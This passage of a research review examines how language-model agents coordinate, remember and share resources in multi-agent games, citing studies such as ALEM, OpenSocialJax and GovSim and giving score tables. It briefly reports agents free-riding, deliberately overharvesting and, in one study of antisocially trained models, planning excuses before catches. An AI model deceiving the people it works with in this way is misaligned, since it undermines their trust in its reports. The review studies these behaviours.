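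The same work added kitchens in which either agent can finish the task alone, so help saves time but is not essential. In the original kitchens, a pair can finish only by cooperating, but finishing does not show that the help arrived promptly.

### Joint tasks in a survival game

ALEM, the game that Tessera and colleagues built, includes the whole range of timing demands. Three agents gather resources, make tools, fight monsters and descend through nine levels. The agents are a warrior, a forager and a miner, each better than the others at certain jobs.

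ALEM runs in discrete steps, called ticks. At every tick, each agent receives the rules, a text description of its surroundings, and its last eight observations and actions. It replies with one primitive action. It can also send a message to its teammates and write a note on a private scratchpad, which it can reread at the next tick.

At the start of each episode, the game turns about a quarter of the eligible trees, rocks and other objects into joint tasks. Each task is either a handover or a synchronous action, and needs two or three agents. Some synchronous tasks are strict, so an agent acting alone gets nothing. Others let an agent succeed alone but give a bonus if teammates join in.

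The difficulty setting leaves the map and the number of joint tasks unchanged, but makes the tasks harder to carry out.

| Setting | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to complete a handover (ticks) | 9–17 | 5–10 | 3–6 |
| Chance that a joint task needs all three agents | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Chance of failing alone at a task that allows it | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Chance of success at another role's job | 70% | 40% | 10% |

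The prompt includes these requirements whenever a joint task is in view. For example, it might state that a tree needs three agents to act in the same tick, and that the agent reading the prompt is four steps away, to the south-west of the tree. During a handover, it shows how many ticks are left.

Tessera and colleagues tested 13 models, with three copies of the same model in each team. They report reward from joint tasks and from ordinary progress separately, each as a percentage of the maximum. A team can earn the reward for each achievement only once per episode.

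Models' scores for ordinary progress and coordination often differed. On the Hard setting, GPT-5.4 had the second-highest score for ordinary progress, 11.8%, but only 4.2% for coordination. Gemma-4-26B, a much smaller model, had 5.9% for ordinary progress and 9.5% for coordination. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best coordination score, 17.5%, about the same as agents trained for a billion ticks.

GPT-5.4's teams did cooperate in other ways. They gave each other resources more often than any other team, about 49 times per evaluation compared with 29 for Gemini. In this game, a request for wood or food stays open for ten ticks, and a teammate can answer it from any distance. This may be why a model can give resources often and still fail at joint tasks with stricter requirements for timing and position.

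### Why acting in the same tick is hardest

Strict synchronous tasks were harder than handovers. On the synchronous tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro obtained 18% of the available reward, averaged over the three difficulty settings. The next best models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, obtained 9%.

A few ticks of slack can make two agents much more likely to coordinate. Suppose both are in place and each independently acts with probability 0.2 at any tick. The chance that both act in a given tick is 0.2², or 4%. In a handover, once one agent has started, the second has several chances to act. If it has five ticks, the chance that it acts in time is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

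Real agents do not have to act at random, though. If a failed attempt at a strict task wastes only a tick, each agent can walk to the tree and keep trying until the others arrive. Once all three are there, they will act together without having agreed on a time. Identical choices help the agents here, whereas in the blocked corridor they keep two cooks stuck.

The harder part may be getting into position. The agents have to pick the same target, stand on different sides of it and face it. An agent that stands behind a teammate hits the teammate instead of the tree. Spatial demands like these already cause trouble when one agent chooses single moves, and a strict task fails if any required agent gets them wrong. Starting an episode with everyone in position would show how much of the failure comes from timing alone.

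The comparison with handovers is also uneven because of how the game awards achievements. An agent can probably earn both handover achievements early, at an ordinary tree or rock. Strict synchronous mining has separate achievements for stone, coal, iron, diamond, sapphire and ruby, some of which require advanced tools. A team that coordinates well but progresses slowly would therefore miss much of the synchronous reward. Progress clearly limits construction scores, since construction needs a large stock of materials as well as agreement on a site. Gemini obtained 7% of the construction reward, and no other model obtained more than 2%.

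Errors in the reply format also do more damage to joint tasks. The software could read only about 62% of Gemma-4-26B's actions. If each unreadable reply leaves an agent idle, the chance that three agents all act in a given tick is 0.62³, or 24%, even if all three chose correctly. Most of the other models made almost no such errors, so format errors cannot explain the low scores in general.

The average coordination score hardly changed when the time for a handover shrank from 9–17 ticks to 3–6, which suggests that tight timing isn't the main obstacle. The average was 6.6% on Easy, 7.0% on Medium and 6.9% on Hard, while Gemini scored 18.0%, 23.4% and 17.5%. Tessera and colleagues suggest that most models coordinate too unreliably for the difficulty setting to matter. Many attempts probably fail before the time limit matters, because the agents never choose a common target or never reach it.

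### What messages, reasoning and notes contribute

Tessera and colleagues removed parts of the scaffold one at a time on the Hard setting. The table shows the effect on two models. Gemini's reasoning cannot be switched off completely, so they set it to the lowest level.

| Change | Gemini 3.1 Pro: coordination (%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro: ordinary progress (%) | Gemma-4-31B: coordination (%) | Gemma-4-31B: ordinary progress (%) |
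|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5 | 13.8 | 8.8 | 7.3 |
| No messages | 5.3 | 11.6 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| Reasoning reduced (Gemini) or disabled (Gemma) | 9.7 | 10.3 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| No scratchpad | 13.1 | 13.6 | 8.6 | 8.6 |

Without messages, both models lost more than half of their coordination score but little or none of their ordinary progress. Less reasoning lowered both scores. Removing the scratchpad probably hurt Gemini's coordination but made almost no difference to Gemma's. The Gemini results come from only ten episodes per condition, so the smaller changes are uncertain.

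Messages can solve a timing problem that observation alone cannot. Suppose three agents must act in the same tick to chop a tree, and the furthest is five steps away. If one agent writes "act now" and acts at tick 10, its teammates read the message at tick 11, which would be too late even if they were already beside the tree. If the message says "act at tick 16" instead, the furthest agent can walk during ticks 11 to 15, and all three can act at tick 16. The one-tick message delay would do no harm in a handover with three ticks available.

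Messages were less useful to the dining philosophers, who could deadlock before reading them. In ALEM, a tree usually stays where it is, so agents can agree to act on a later tick.

Agents can wait for a condition instead of acting at a fixed time. In one episode, a Gemini agent chose a tree, assigned each teammate a side and asked them to wait until everyone was ready. The agents can see each other's positions, so they can all tell when the last one arrives.

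To see how often messages did this, Tessera and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, classify 2,375 messages from normal runs at all three difficulty settings, without telling it who wrote them.

| Content of the message | Gemini 3.1 Pro (%) | Gemma-4-31B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates the timing of actions | 35.7 | 21.7 |
| Proposes or refers to a shared target | 39.1 | 30.6 |
| Assigns an action to a teammate | 41.1 | 31.1 |

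The largest difference was in timing, and it was the only one of the three that remained clear in the Hard setting alone. This fits Gemini's higher coordination score but does not show that the timing messages caused it. The two models differ in many other ways, and the researchers did not classify messages from the runs with parts removed. The classifier also belongs to the same family as Gemini 3.1 Pro, and nobody checked its labels against human ones, although it was fairly consistent when it classified a sample twice. A more direct test would delete the references to time from each message but keep the targets and assignments.

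An agreement to act six ticks later, at tick 16, is useful only if the agent still follows it then. Gemini's notes contained an ordered plan in 68.7% of cases, and some listed an action for each coming tick. Gemma's notes contained an ordered plan in 32.5% of cases, and often repeated coordinates that the next observation would include. This may be why losing the scratchpad affected Gemini more.

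With less reasoning, Gemini's average message shrank from 132 characters to 53, and its tick-by-tick plans almost disappeared. Gemma wrote longer notes, apparently doing some of its reasoning there, but its scores still fell.

Agents may also coordinate better with copies of themselves because they phrase and interpret plans in the same way. Tessera and colleagues tested six mixed-model teams. All six coordinated worse than the average of their members' single-model teams, by a mean of 3.3 percentage points, though five made more ordinary progress. Coordination also depended on which model took which role. A team of Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Gemma models scored 5.0% for coordination with Gemini as the warrior and 8.6% when the roles rotated and Gemini became the miner, both below the 11.9% average for the single-model teams.

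### What the agents know about joint tasks

The scaffold also determines whether the agents know that a task needs more than one of them. In the Hard setting, Tessera and colleagues tested Gemma-4-31B with three amounts of information and allowed messages in all three cases.

| Information in the prompt | Coordination (%) | Ordinary progress (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and names of achievements | 1.8 | 7.1 |
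| The same, with a guide to the game | 0.7 | 10.1 |
| The same guide, with rules for joint tasks and live cues about each one | 8.8 | 7.3 |

With the general guide but no information about joint tasks, Gemma scored 0.7% for coordination, lower than the 3.8% it scored with this information but without messages. Agents that can talk still need to know which tasks require cooperation. Without this information, they may not be able to tell a tree that needs three agents from any other tree.

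The same frozen model improved from 0.7% to 8.8%, so the scaffold accounts for a large part of the failure in the poorly informed condition. The rules and the live cues were introduced together, so it is unclear which helped more. Ordinary progress fell when both were present, perhaps because the agents spent more time trying to complete joint tasks. Even with both, Gemma missed more than 90% of the coordination reward.

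## Long episodes: memory, accumulated errors and exhausted harvests

An agent that moves, waits and cooperates well for a few ticks must keep doing so until the episode ends, often 400 or 1,000 ticks later. A longer episode requires more decisions, which gives agents more chances to make mistakes, including ones they cannot undo. Its history may also no longer fit in the prompt, so the scaffold has to drop or summarise part of it.

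### How small errors add up

If an agent avoids a fatal error with probability p at each decision, its chance of getting through t decisions is

P(success) = pᵗ

With a 1% chance of a fatal error per decision, an agent gets through 400 decisions only 1.8% of the time (0.99⁴⁰⁰). If it chooses multi-step options, so that it makes only 160 decisions, it succeeds 20% of the time (0.99¹⁶⁰). Lowering the error rate to 0.1% helps more, raising the chance of getting through all 400 decisions to 67%.

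*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that this formula assumes the error rate stays constant and the agent never corrects a mistake.

They tested the first assumption with a task that needs no planning. The model receives a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn it gets one word and adds that word's number to a running total. Most models were almost perfectly accurate on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model in the first group tested, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

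To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of the model's earlier answers. With a fully correct record, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. When they inserted wrong answers, accuracy dropped, even in larger models. A model is apparently more likely to make a mistake when the record contains its earlier ones. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Removing the history also reduced the problem in models without reasoning.

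This effect could make an agent in a game repeat a useless action, but it cannot explain how the repetition began in the Clean Up trace, where the frozen Qwen3-4B fired into the sand at the first tick.

### Which mistakes an agent can undo

The second assumption rarely holds in these games. A cook can step back after a wrong move or pick up an onion left on the wrong counter. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of 400 decisions and each mistake wastes three ticks, it loses about 12 ticks, or 3% of the episode.

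Recovery also depends on noticing the mistake. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, models do not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. A game provides this feedback by sending the agent its true position at every tick, whereas a model adding up numbers may carry a wrong total forward.

Some mistakes are permanent. A player who eats the last apple in a patch stops it from regrowing, and the feedback comes too late to prevent this. More agents also create more chances for this mistake, since five agents choosing at every tick make 400 decisions in 80 ticks and any of them can take the last apple. In an orchard with several patches, however, a single error seldom ends the whole harvest.

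*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows how rare errors can end a long game that has no movement. In GovSim, five agents share a pool of up to 100 units. Each names an amount to take, and whatever remains doubles, up to 100. If each agent takes 10, the remaining 50 units grow back to 100. If one agent takes 20 by mistake, 40 units remain and grow to 80, so the pool survives, but if all five take 20, nothing is left.

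The researchers prompted each agent to work out a fair division from the situation all the agents shared. In most rounds, the agents divided the sustainable half of the pool. Occasionally they divided the whole pool, which ended the game. In 120-round games, half of the runs had ended by round 12 in a version about a pasture, and by round 28 in one about river pollution. If the risk was the same in every round, these figures imply a chance of collapse of about 5.6% per round in the pasture version and 2.4% in the river version.

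### When the history no longer fits

An agent also needs to remember what it has learned, and the scaffold largely determines whether it can. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar grid-based puzzle games in which the player must discover the rules and the goal without instructions. Scores depend on how many actions the model needs compared with people.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from September 2026 for the same model in two scaffolds. In the standard scaffold, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other scaffold uses features designed by OpenAI to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to shorten long conversations by replacing old material with a summary (compaction).

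| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold (%) | Scaffold with OpenAI's features (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The best scores were 62.7% and 99.9%. The gap remains large at every level of effort, so most of it comes from the scaffold. Astra also ran about 3.7 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens with OpenAI's features on the games it solved in both scaffolds. Better memory could therefore reduce decision latency too, since the model wouldn't have to work out the game again before each move.

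OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard scaffold discarded the model's reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI retained the reasoning and switched on compaction. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra support its explanation. Both comparisons combine the two changes, so they do not show how much each contributes.

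Comparing scores from different scaffolds can also exaggerate progress between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises news coverage, including the site's own, for comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored using the standard scaffold.

Sinha and colleagues, by contrast, improved some models by removing their history. The results probably differ because the histories contain different information. In their task, a model needs only the latest total and the next word, so old answers add little except mistakes to copy, whereas a player discovering the rules of a puzzle needs its earlier conclusions.

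ARC-AGI-3 is a single-player, turn-based test with fixed rules. It shows that a scaffold can hide much of a model's ability in a long game, but not that the same scaffold features would help an agent keep up with a live game or with a partner whose behavior changes. When a partner's behavior changes, the agent's earlier conclusions about what that partner will do can become wrong.

### Five trials in the same world

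OpenSocialJax tests memory in a team. Guo and colleagues put five copies of a model in a version of Clean Up or Commons Harvest for five trials of up to 400 ticks each. The map and hidden rules stay the same across trials, but the positions, apples and river reset. Each agent chooses one primitive action per call, so a full run can take 10,000 calls. The researchers ran each of eight models on three sets of maps and rules.

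Code records what the agent has discovered and summarises earlier trials, so the prompt does not grow into one long conversation. The agent also keeps its own notes. After each trial, it rewrites them as a short list of lessons, and the scaffold deletes the rest.

In the cleaning game, only seven of the 16 possible pairs of basic tools work, and agents have to find out which pairs work and what kind of dirt each removes. In the harvest game, apples come in different colours and ripen over time, and hidden rules set how many points an apple is worth at each stage. In one episode, for example, a cyan apple was worth 1 point unripe, 0.25 ripe and 0.5 over-ripe.

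Almost every model earned more in the second cleaning trial than in the first. Claude Opus 5.5's return jumped and stayed high, while several other models' returns peaked in the second trial and then declined. The table shows how quickly the teams ate their first apple in the cleaning game and how well they used what they knew in the harvest game.

| Model | Cleaning: tick of first apple, trial 1 | Cleaning: tick of first apple, trials 2–5 | Harvest: payoffs known by the end (%) | Harvest: apples eaten before their best stage (%) | Harvest: points per agent |
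|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 157 | 47 | 76 | 20 | 13.5 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 145 | 74 | 78 | 38 | 10.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 209 | 179 | 72 | 41 | 9.3 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 142 | 94 | 63 | 49 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 299 | 188 | 76 | 55 | 8.9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 237 | 153 | 73 | 53 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 390 | 257 | 69 | 51 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 170 | 75 | 71 | 55 | 8.3 |

In the cleaning game, agents made nearly all their tool discoveries in the first two trials. This did not necessarily limit the team, because agents could specialise in different tools. In the harvest game, agents kept learning payoffs through all five trials, but their returns did not rise to match. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash knew as many payoffs as Claude and still ate more than half of its apples too early.

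### Remembering the wrong lesson

Forgetting does not explain why several models declined in the cleaning game. The agents remembered that harvesting had paid well and stopped cleaning. Guo and colleagues measured this with the effective number of cleaners,

1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + s₅²)

where sᵢ is agent i's share of the team's cleaning. It is 5 if everyone cleans equally, 2 if two agents do half each, and 1 if one agent does everything. It fell across the trials for nearly every model.

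Fewer cleaners can mean sensible specialisation, so the researchers also checked total cleaning. Claude and Gemma 4 kept it high. GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned less in later trials and earned less, which suggests free-riding.

One GPT-6-Sol agent ate 10 apples in the first trial and 15 in the second without clearing any dirt. It began the third trial with notes to let three named teammates clean while it harvested. It did not set off to check the river until tick 116, when it could see no apples and all four teammates were in the orchard too. The agent had remembered its earlier strategy, but that strategy depended on the others continuing to clean.

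### Three causes of an exhausted orchard

No team kept its orchard alive for a full trial of the harvest game. Teams of every model except Claude stripped their orchards early in every trial and did not make them last longer with experience. Claude's orchards lasted much longer, and longest in the second trial.

A low score or an empty orchard does not reveal the reason. Each of the three likely causes would produce different behaviour.

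| Cause | Behaviour to look for | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Poor movement | The agent steps onto apples it meant to leave, or cannot reach another patch | Let a planner do the moving |
| Poor foresight | It strips a patch even when alone, and may expect the patch to recover | Put it in an orchard by itself |
| A choice to take more | It describes regrowth correctly and holds back alone, but not among rivals | Change its partners or its reward |

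Poor movement is the least likely cause here. Agents that cannot navigate tend to leave apples on the trees, as Mao and Perrault's frozen models did. In OpenSocialJax, a tree whose apple rots grows a new one whether or not there are other apples nearby, so an unpicked orchard should keep producing apples. An agent could still step onto the last apple by accident, but the prompt lists the immediate effect of each move.

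Poor foresight is harder to rule out. Guo and colleagues tell every agent that a patch eaten bare will produce nothing for the rest of the trial, so the agents have the rule but may still fail to apply it in time. In one first trial, a Claude agent and a teammate had stripped a patch by tick 64. The agent then wrote itself a lesson, "Never take the last 3 of a patch." This looks like poor foresight followed by learning.

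Yuan and colleagues found a clearer miscalculation in GovSim. Some agents calculated how much they could take while letting the pool recover, but did so as if they were the only harvester. Each concluded that it could take half the pool, which is sustainable for one agent but causes a collapse when there are five. Other agents didn't make this error, but they predicted that everyone else would take a lot and decided to take theirs first, which also made the pool collapse.

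The best evidence of deliberate overharvesting in OpenSocialJax comes from teams of five different models. When Claude played with copies of itself, it often waited for apples to regrow. In the mixed team, it still picked apples at their most valuable stage, so it could still move and judge ripeness. But it stopped leaving apples to regrow, and it wrote in one note, "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile. Eat fast." Its return fell to the level of the other models, and the orchard ran out as early as it did when those models played with copies of themselves.

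Copies of Claude reached a similar conclusion about each other. From the third trial, almost all of them wrote that restraint would not benefit them because others would take the apples. They may have been right about their own individual scores. When the researchers told some GPT-6-Luna agents to care about the group and others to care only about themselves, the selfish agents scored higher regardless of how many of their teammates were cooperative.

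The scaffold also contributes to this choice, because the normal prompt tells each agent that only its own points count. The agents have no way to talk to each other, so they cannot agree on a limit. A team that depletes the orchard under these conditions may be following its instructions competently.

Training can directly change how much agents choose to harvest. In *Social Priors* (2026), groups of models trained to be prosocial sustained a shared fishery for substantially longer than groups trained to be antisocial. One antisocial agent planned its excuses before each month's catch, so its catches are hard to explain as miscalculations.

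For the other seven models in OpenSocialJax, the cause is uncertain. Eating an apple before its best stage could be poor planning or a reasonable response to rivals who will not wait. Guo and colleagues tested only teams of five, so they had no solo test to separate these explanations.

Recording how many neighbours each apple has when an agent eats it would show over-harvesting long before the orchard is empty. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019) treats eating an apple with few neighbours as the antisocial action in a similar game. Checking what restraint could have achieved would also help. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) does this for agents sharing an energy reserve by calculating whether a central planner could have sustained the reserve.

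One agent can also achieve more alone by cleaning than by restraint, because cleaning benefits everyone, while other agents can eat the apples it leaves on a tree. In the mixed cleaning team, Claude kept clearing the river while two other models almost stopped. The team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's own, although Claude earned far less than it did among copies of itself.

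OpenSocialJax has no trained policy for comparison. Its one baseline is the simple apple-eating program in the harvest game, and only Claude and GPT-6-Sol were clearly ahead of it. Guo and colleagues describe training agents to adapt to the hidden rules as an open challenge.

Trained agents over-harvest in simpler versions of the game too. According to *Gossip Agents* (2026), earlier research found that these agents first explore, then strip the orchard, and finally learn to fire a beam that temporarily removes rivals. The apples then last because fewer players are eating, not because anyone holds back. Claude tried something similar in the mixed team, where agents could also use a beam to send each other back to the start, but noted that hitting the worst offender "once or twice did not stop it".

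## What comparisons with trained policies measure

The OpenSocialJax evaluation included no trained policies, so its scores cannot show whether a policy with enough training would have kept the orchard alive. Other researchers have put language-model agents and trained policies in the same game. A gap between their scores shows which kind of controller plays better only if both played under the same conditions, and they often did not.

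### What has to be equal

Six conditions can raise or lower a score without any change in the quality of the player's decisions:

- **Observations.** Both players should receive the same facts. A text that lists every apple with its coordinates does work that a network has to learn to do for itself. Written rules count too, because a trained policy has to discover by trial and error what a language model can read in its prompt.
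- **Action set.** A player that names a destination and lets code walk there avoids most of the movement errors open to a player that chooses every step.
- **Moves per tick.** A player that moves twice as often can collect more apples with equally good decisions.
- **Practice.** Trained policies play millions of ticks before the test and frozen models play none. But a frozen model may have read about the game during its own training, and its developers may have improved the prompt after watching it play.
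- **Partners.** A policy tested with the partners it trained with already knows their habits.
- **Scoring.** Both sides need the same rewards and episode length, and enough test episodes to rule out luck.

How much each condition matters depends on the question. A researcher who wants to know which complete system earns more points can give the language model a planner and the trained policy a billion ticks of practice. The result will not show whether the language model could have steered without the planner.

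Two comparisons from earlier sections were uneven. ProAgent had a path planner that the trained policies lacked, and Gallego's programs beat a Q-learner that had trained for only a million ticks.

### Trained bots as neighbours in Commons Harvest

In *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?*, Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues (2024) put three language-model agents and two trained bots in the same game of Commons Harvest. The language-model agents used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long outdated. In each round, each of these agents chose a high-level action, such as going to a position, exploring or immobilizing another player, which code then carried out, usually over several moves. The bots moved once for every two moves by the language-model agents.

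This rule could refer to one agent's moves or to all three agents' moves combined. If each agent walks six tiles, each bot makes three moves under the first reading. Under the second, the agents' moves total 18, so each bot makes nine, more than any single agent. Either way, the bots no longer follow Melting Pot's normal rules, where every character can move at every tick.

The language models also had help with their observations. They had trouble reading the map as a grid of symbols, so code converted it into written descriptions of nearby objects with their coordinates. The descriptions also included which tree each apple belonged to and what had changed since the agent's last turn. An agent that knows which apples share a tree can more easily avoid eating a tree's last apple.

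These differences would make it unfair to compare how many apples each side ate, but Mosquera and colleagues mainly wanted to see whether language-model agents would cooperate. The bots served as difficult neighbours, over-harvesting and attacking anyone nearby. The agents tended to cooperate but did not clearly understand how to cooperate effectively. Even this result may depend on the bots' speed, because faster bots would strip the orchard sooner.

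### Hypothetical Minds and its planner

Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, made a direct comparison. Their agent, which has the same name as the paper and is one of those that Goel and colleagues later tested, used GPT-4 in four Melting Pot games. It writes several hypotheses about another player's strategy, such as "always plays rock", and uses each one to predict what that player will do next. It then updates the value V of each hypothesis:

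V ← V + 0.3 · (r − V)

Here r is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. If V starts at 0, four correct predictions in a row raise it to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and then 0.76. Once V reaches 0.7, the agent bases its plans on that hypothesis. A single wrong prediction would then lower V from 0.76 to 0.23, and the agent would start looking for a better explanation.

The language model writes commands such as `move_to((11, 7), (9, 5))` rather than choosing single moves. Code then finds the shortest route with A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, avoiding walls and, where possible, objects that the agent doesn't want to pick up. Another command turns the agent towards an opponent and fires when the opponent is in range.

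Code also prepares the observations. It cuts the game image into 8-by-8-pixel squares and compares each with examples that the researchers labelled by hand, including characters facing every direction. The model then receives a list of objects with their coordinates and a list of tiles it can walk to. In the kitchen game, the code also describes what the partner has just done, such as picking up a dish.

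Cross and colleagues compared this agent with two trained agents, neither of which had the planner. One was trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, for 100 million ticks in a population of similar agents. The other, OPRE, learns a set of responses to other players' strategies and a controller that carries them out. They took OPRE's scores from an earlier Melting Pot study and estimated that such trained agents practise for more than a billion ticks.

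GPT-4 had no practice in the games, but its prompts contained the rules and some advice. In Running With Scissors, players collect resources that stand for rock, paper or scissors and then challenge each other to duels. The prompt for the eight-player version includes advice to seek a duel after collecting four to six resources. A trained agent has to learn such habits by playing.

The table gives the average score over all test scenarios in each game. The language-model agents played five episodes per scenario. The other language-model agents used the same planner but did not test hypotheses.

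| Game | Hypothetical Minds | Best other language-model agent | PPO | OPRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running With Scissors, two players | 44.9 | 16.7 | −0.9 | 0.0 |
| Running With Scissors, eight players | 14.3 | 2.7 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Collaborative Cooking | 518.0 | 383.7 | 110.0 | 40.0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 40.8 | 39.2 | 16.4 | 48.8 |

Much of Hypothetical Minds' lead in Running With Scissors comes from working out the opponent's strategy. The other language-model agents had the same help with movement but scored far less. In the two-player version, Hypothetical Minds earned about zero or less per duel while gathering information, and consistently high rewards after confirming a hypothesis.

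### Why the trained cooks did so badly

The cooking game's kitchen is divided like the one in Asymmetric Advantages, so either cook can make soup alone. Cross and colleagues tested each agent with three partners.

| Agent | Skilled partner | Semi-skilled partner | Partner who never moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical Minds | 628.3 | 498.8 | 426.8 |
| PlanReAct (plans first, then acts) | 402.9 | 455.6 | 292.6 |
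| Reflexion | 292.6 | 402.9 | 398.1 |
| ReAct | 225.4 | 254.2 | 383.7 |
| PPO | 244.0 | 86.0 | 0.0 |
| OPRE | 21.5 | 36.6 | 62.0 |

PPO scored zero when its partner stood still. According to Cross and colleagues, it had learned to specialise while training with partners who did the rest of the work. With the skilled partner, it scored about the same as ReAct, so an agent with GPT-4 and a planner did not always outscore PPO. Such agents struggled, for instance, when they tried to add tomatoes to a full pot.

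In the kitchen, Hypothetical Minds also had a step in which the model checked whether its last plan had worked. Cross and colleagues added this step so that the model would not keep repeating plans that changed nothing, such as picking up a tomato while holding a dish. Reflexion had a similar step, but PlanReAct and ReAct did not, so some of Hypothetical Minds' lead over those two may come from this check rather than from its hypotheses about the partner.

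The policies trained with PPO were also weak for trained policies. Carroll and colleagues' networks learned to make soup in Overcooked-AI with a small fraction of the training PPO had here. The reward may be one reason, because Melting Pot's kitchen does not by default give the extra points for useful steps that helped those networks early in training. The low scores are therefore poor evidence of a limit on trained policies in general.

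The ranking changed in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where players collect resources that stand for cooperating or defecting before they meet. OPRE had the highest score in eight of the ten scenarios. It earned 102.5 points to Hypothetical Minds' 78.7 against a partner that usually cooperates, where the best strategy is to defect every time. Hypothetical Minds earned 52.5 points to OPRE's 37.4 against a partner that copies the other player's last choice, where steady cooperation scores highest.

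Cross and colleagues suggest that OPRE collected resources more efficiently than the GPT-4 agent because the latter often crossed the map unnecessarily. They conclude that language-model agents reason better about others' goals but lack the low-level control that reinforcement learning provides. The planner can't fully make up for this, since it finds the shortest route to whatever tile the model names, even if another tile would have been better.

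The trained agents and the language-model agents faced the same test partners, which is the comparison's main strength, but their observations, actions and practice all differed. Only the language-model agents used the planner, and all of them did, so the scores do not show how much it contributed.

### The four kinds of player in ALEM

Tessera and colleagues came closer to equal conditions in ALEM, their survival game for teams of three. They tested language models, trained agents, a scripted policy and a team of people. Every character makes at most one primitive move per tick, whoever controls it, and all teams earn points for the same achievements, but the other conditions varied.

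| Condition | Language models | Trained agents | Scripted policy | Human team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Local view in text, with written rules | Local view as numbers, without written rules | Everything in the game | Local view as a picture, with written rules |
| Communication | Up to 400 characters per tick | A few fixed signals | Not needed, since one program moves all three | Free conversation |
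| Practice | None | 100 million or 1 billion ticks | Its designers adjusted it on the test worlds | No practice round, but the players were authors of the study |
| Partners | Usually copies of the same model | Agents from the same training run | The same program | Each other |
| Amount of testing | 10 or 20 episodes per setting | Five training runs per setting | Five episodes per setting | One session each on Easy and Hard |

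The trained agents' observations included the requirements of each joint task, such as how many agents had to act and how much time remained in a handover. Code also ruled out actions that could not work, much as the prompt listed the available actions for the language models.

The scores below are again percentages of the maximum reward of each kind.

| Player | Easy: coordination | Easy: ordinary progress | Hard: coordination | Hard: ordinary progress |
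|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 language models | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 5.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.0 | 18.1 | 17.5 | 13.8 |
| Trained for 100 million ticks | 20.0 | 11.6 | 5.6 | 12.2 |
| Trained for 1 billion ticks | 22.0 | 21.0 | 17.6 | 13.6 |
| Scripted policy | 36.5 | 27.1 | 17.0 | 7.3 |
| Human team | 28.3 | 25.3 | 18.9 | 24.4 |

On Hard, Gemini's coordination score of 17.5% almost equals the 17.6% of the agents trained for a billion ticks. Gemini's score comes from only ten episodes, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 13.5% to 21.5%. Gemini was also the best of 13 models, while the trained scores come from the best of four algorithms in each setting. The average language model scored well below the agents trained for a billion ticks.

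The result on Hard depends on when training stops. After 100 million ticks, the trained agents scored about a third as high as Gemini on coordination. Tessera and colleagues continued training the strongest algorithm on Hard for 3 billion ticks. Its total score, which combines both kinds of reward, reached 18%, compared with 15.4% for Gemini. Its coordination score was still rising.

This game runs so fast that training a policy for a billion ticks takes less than two days on one graphics processor. Running an open-weight language model for 20 episodes took 10 to 30 hours on three. The language model needs less practice in the game but far more computation for each decision.

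### What the script and the human team add

The scripted policy shows how well a program can do when it doesn't have to search for anything or agree with other agents. It has access to the whole map, chooses the actions of all three characters and can simulate the next tick before each move. If the simulation shows an injury or a death, it tries other moves. It had the highest coordination score on Easy but scored about the same as Gemini on Hard.

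The best possible score on Hard could be well above 17%, because the script follows fixed priorities and attempts only joint tasks with enough free tiles around the target. Tessera and colleagues describe it as a reference point, not an upper bound. Still, the script does poorly even with full information and central control, so a low percentage on Hard is partly due to the game itself.

The human team scored highest overall on Hard, although the players stopped after only 455 of the 10,000 available ticks, with everyone still alive. On Easy, all three characters had died after 478 ticks.

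The people had advantages over the agents. They shared one keyboard and chose in turn, and the game advanced only after all three had decided. They could also talk throughout, so the last player could know what the others had chosen. Language-model agents choose at the same time, and their messages arrive one tick later. The human scores therefore don't measure how well people would synchronize their actions when choosing simultaneously.

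ALEM waits for every kind of player to decide, so the trained networks gain nothing here from deciding almost instantly. The session on Hard had a two-hour limit, which allows up to about 16 seconds for each round of three decisions.

### Why trained agents never built anything

The trained agents usually score higher than Gemini, but in construction they scored lower. Averaged over the three difficulty settings, Gemini earned 7% of the reward and the agents trained for a billion ticks earned 0%.

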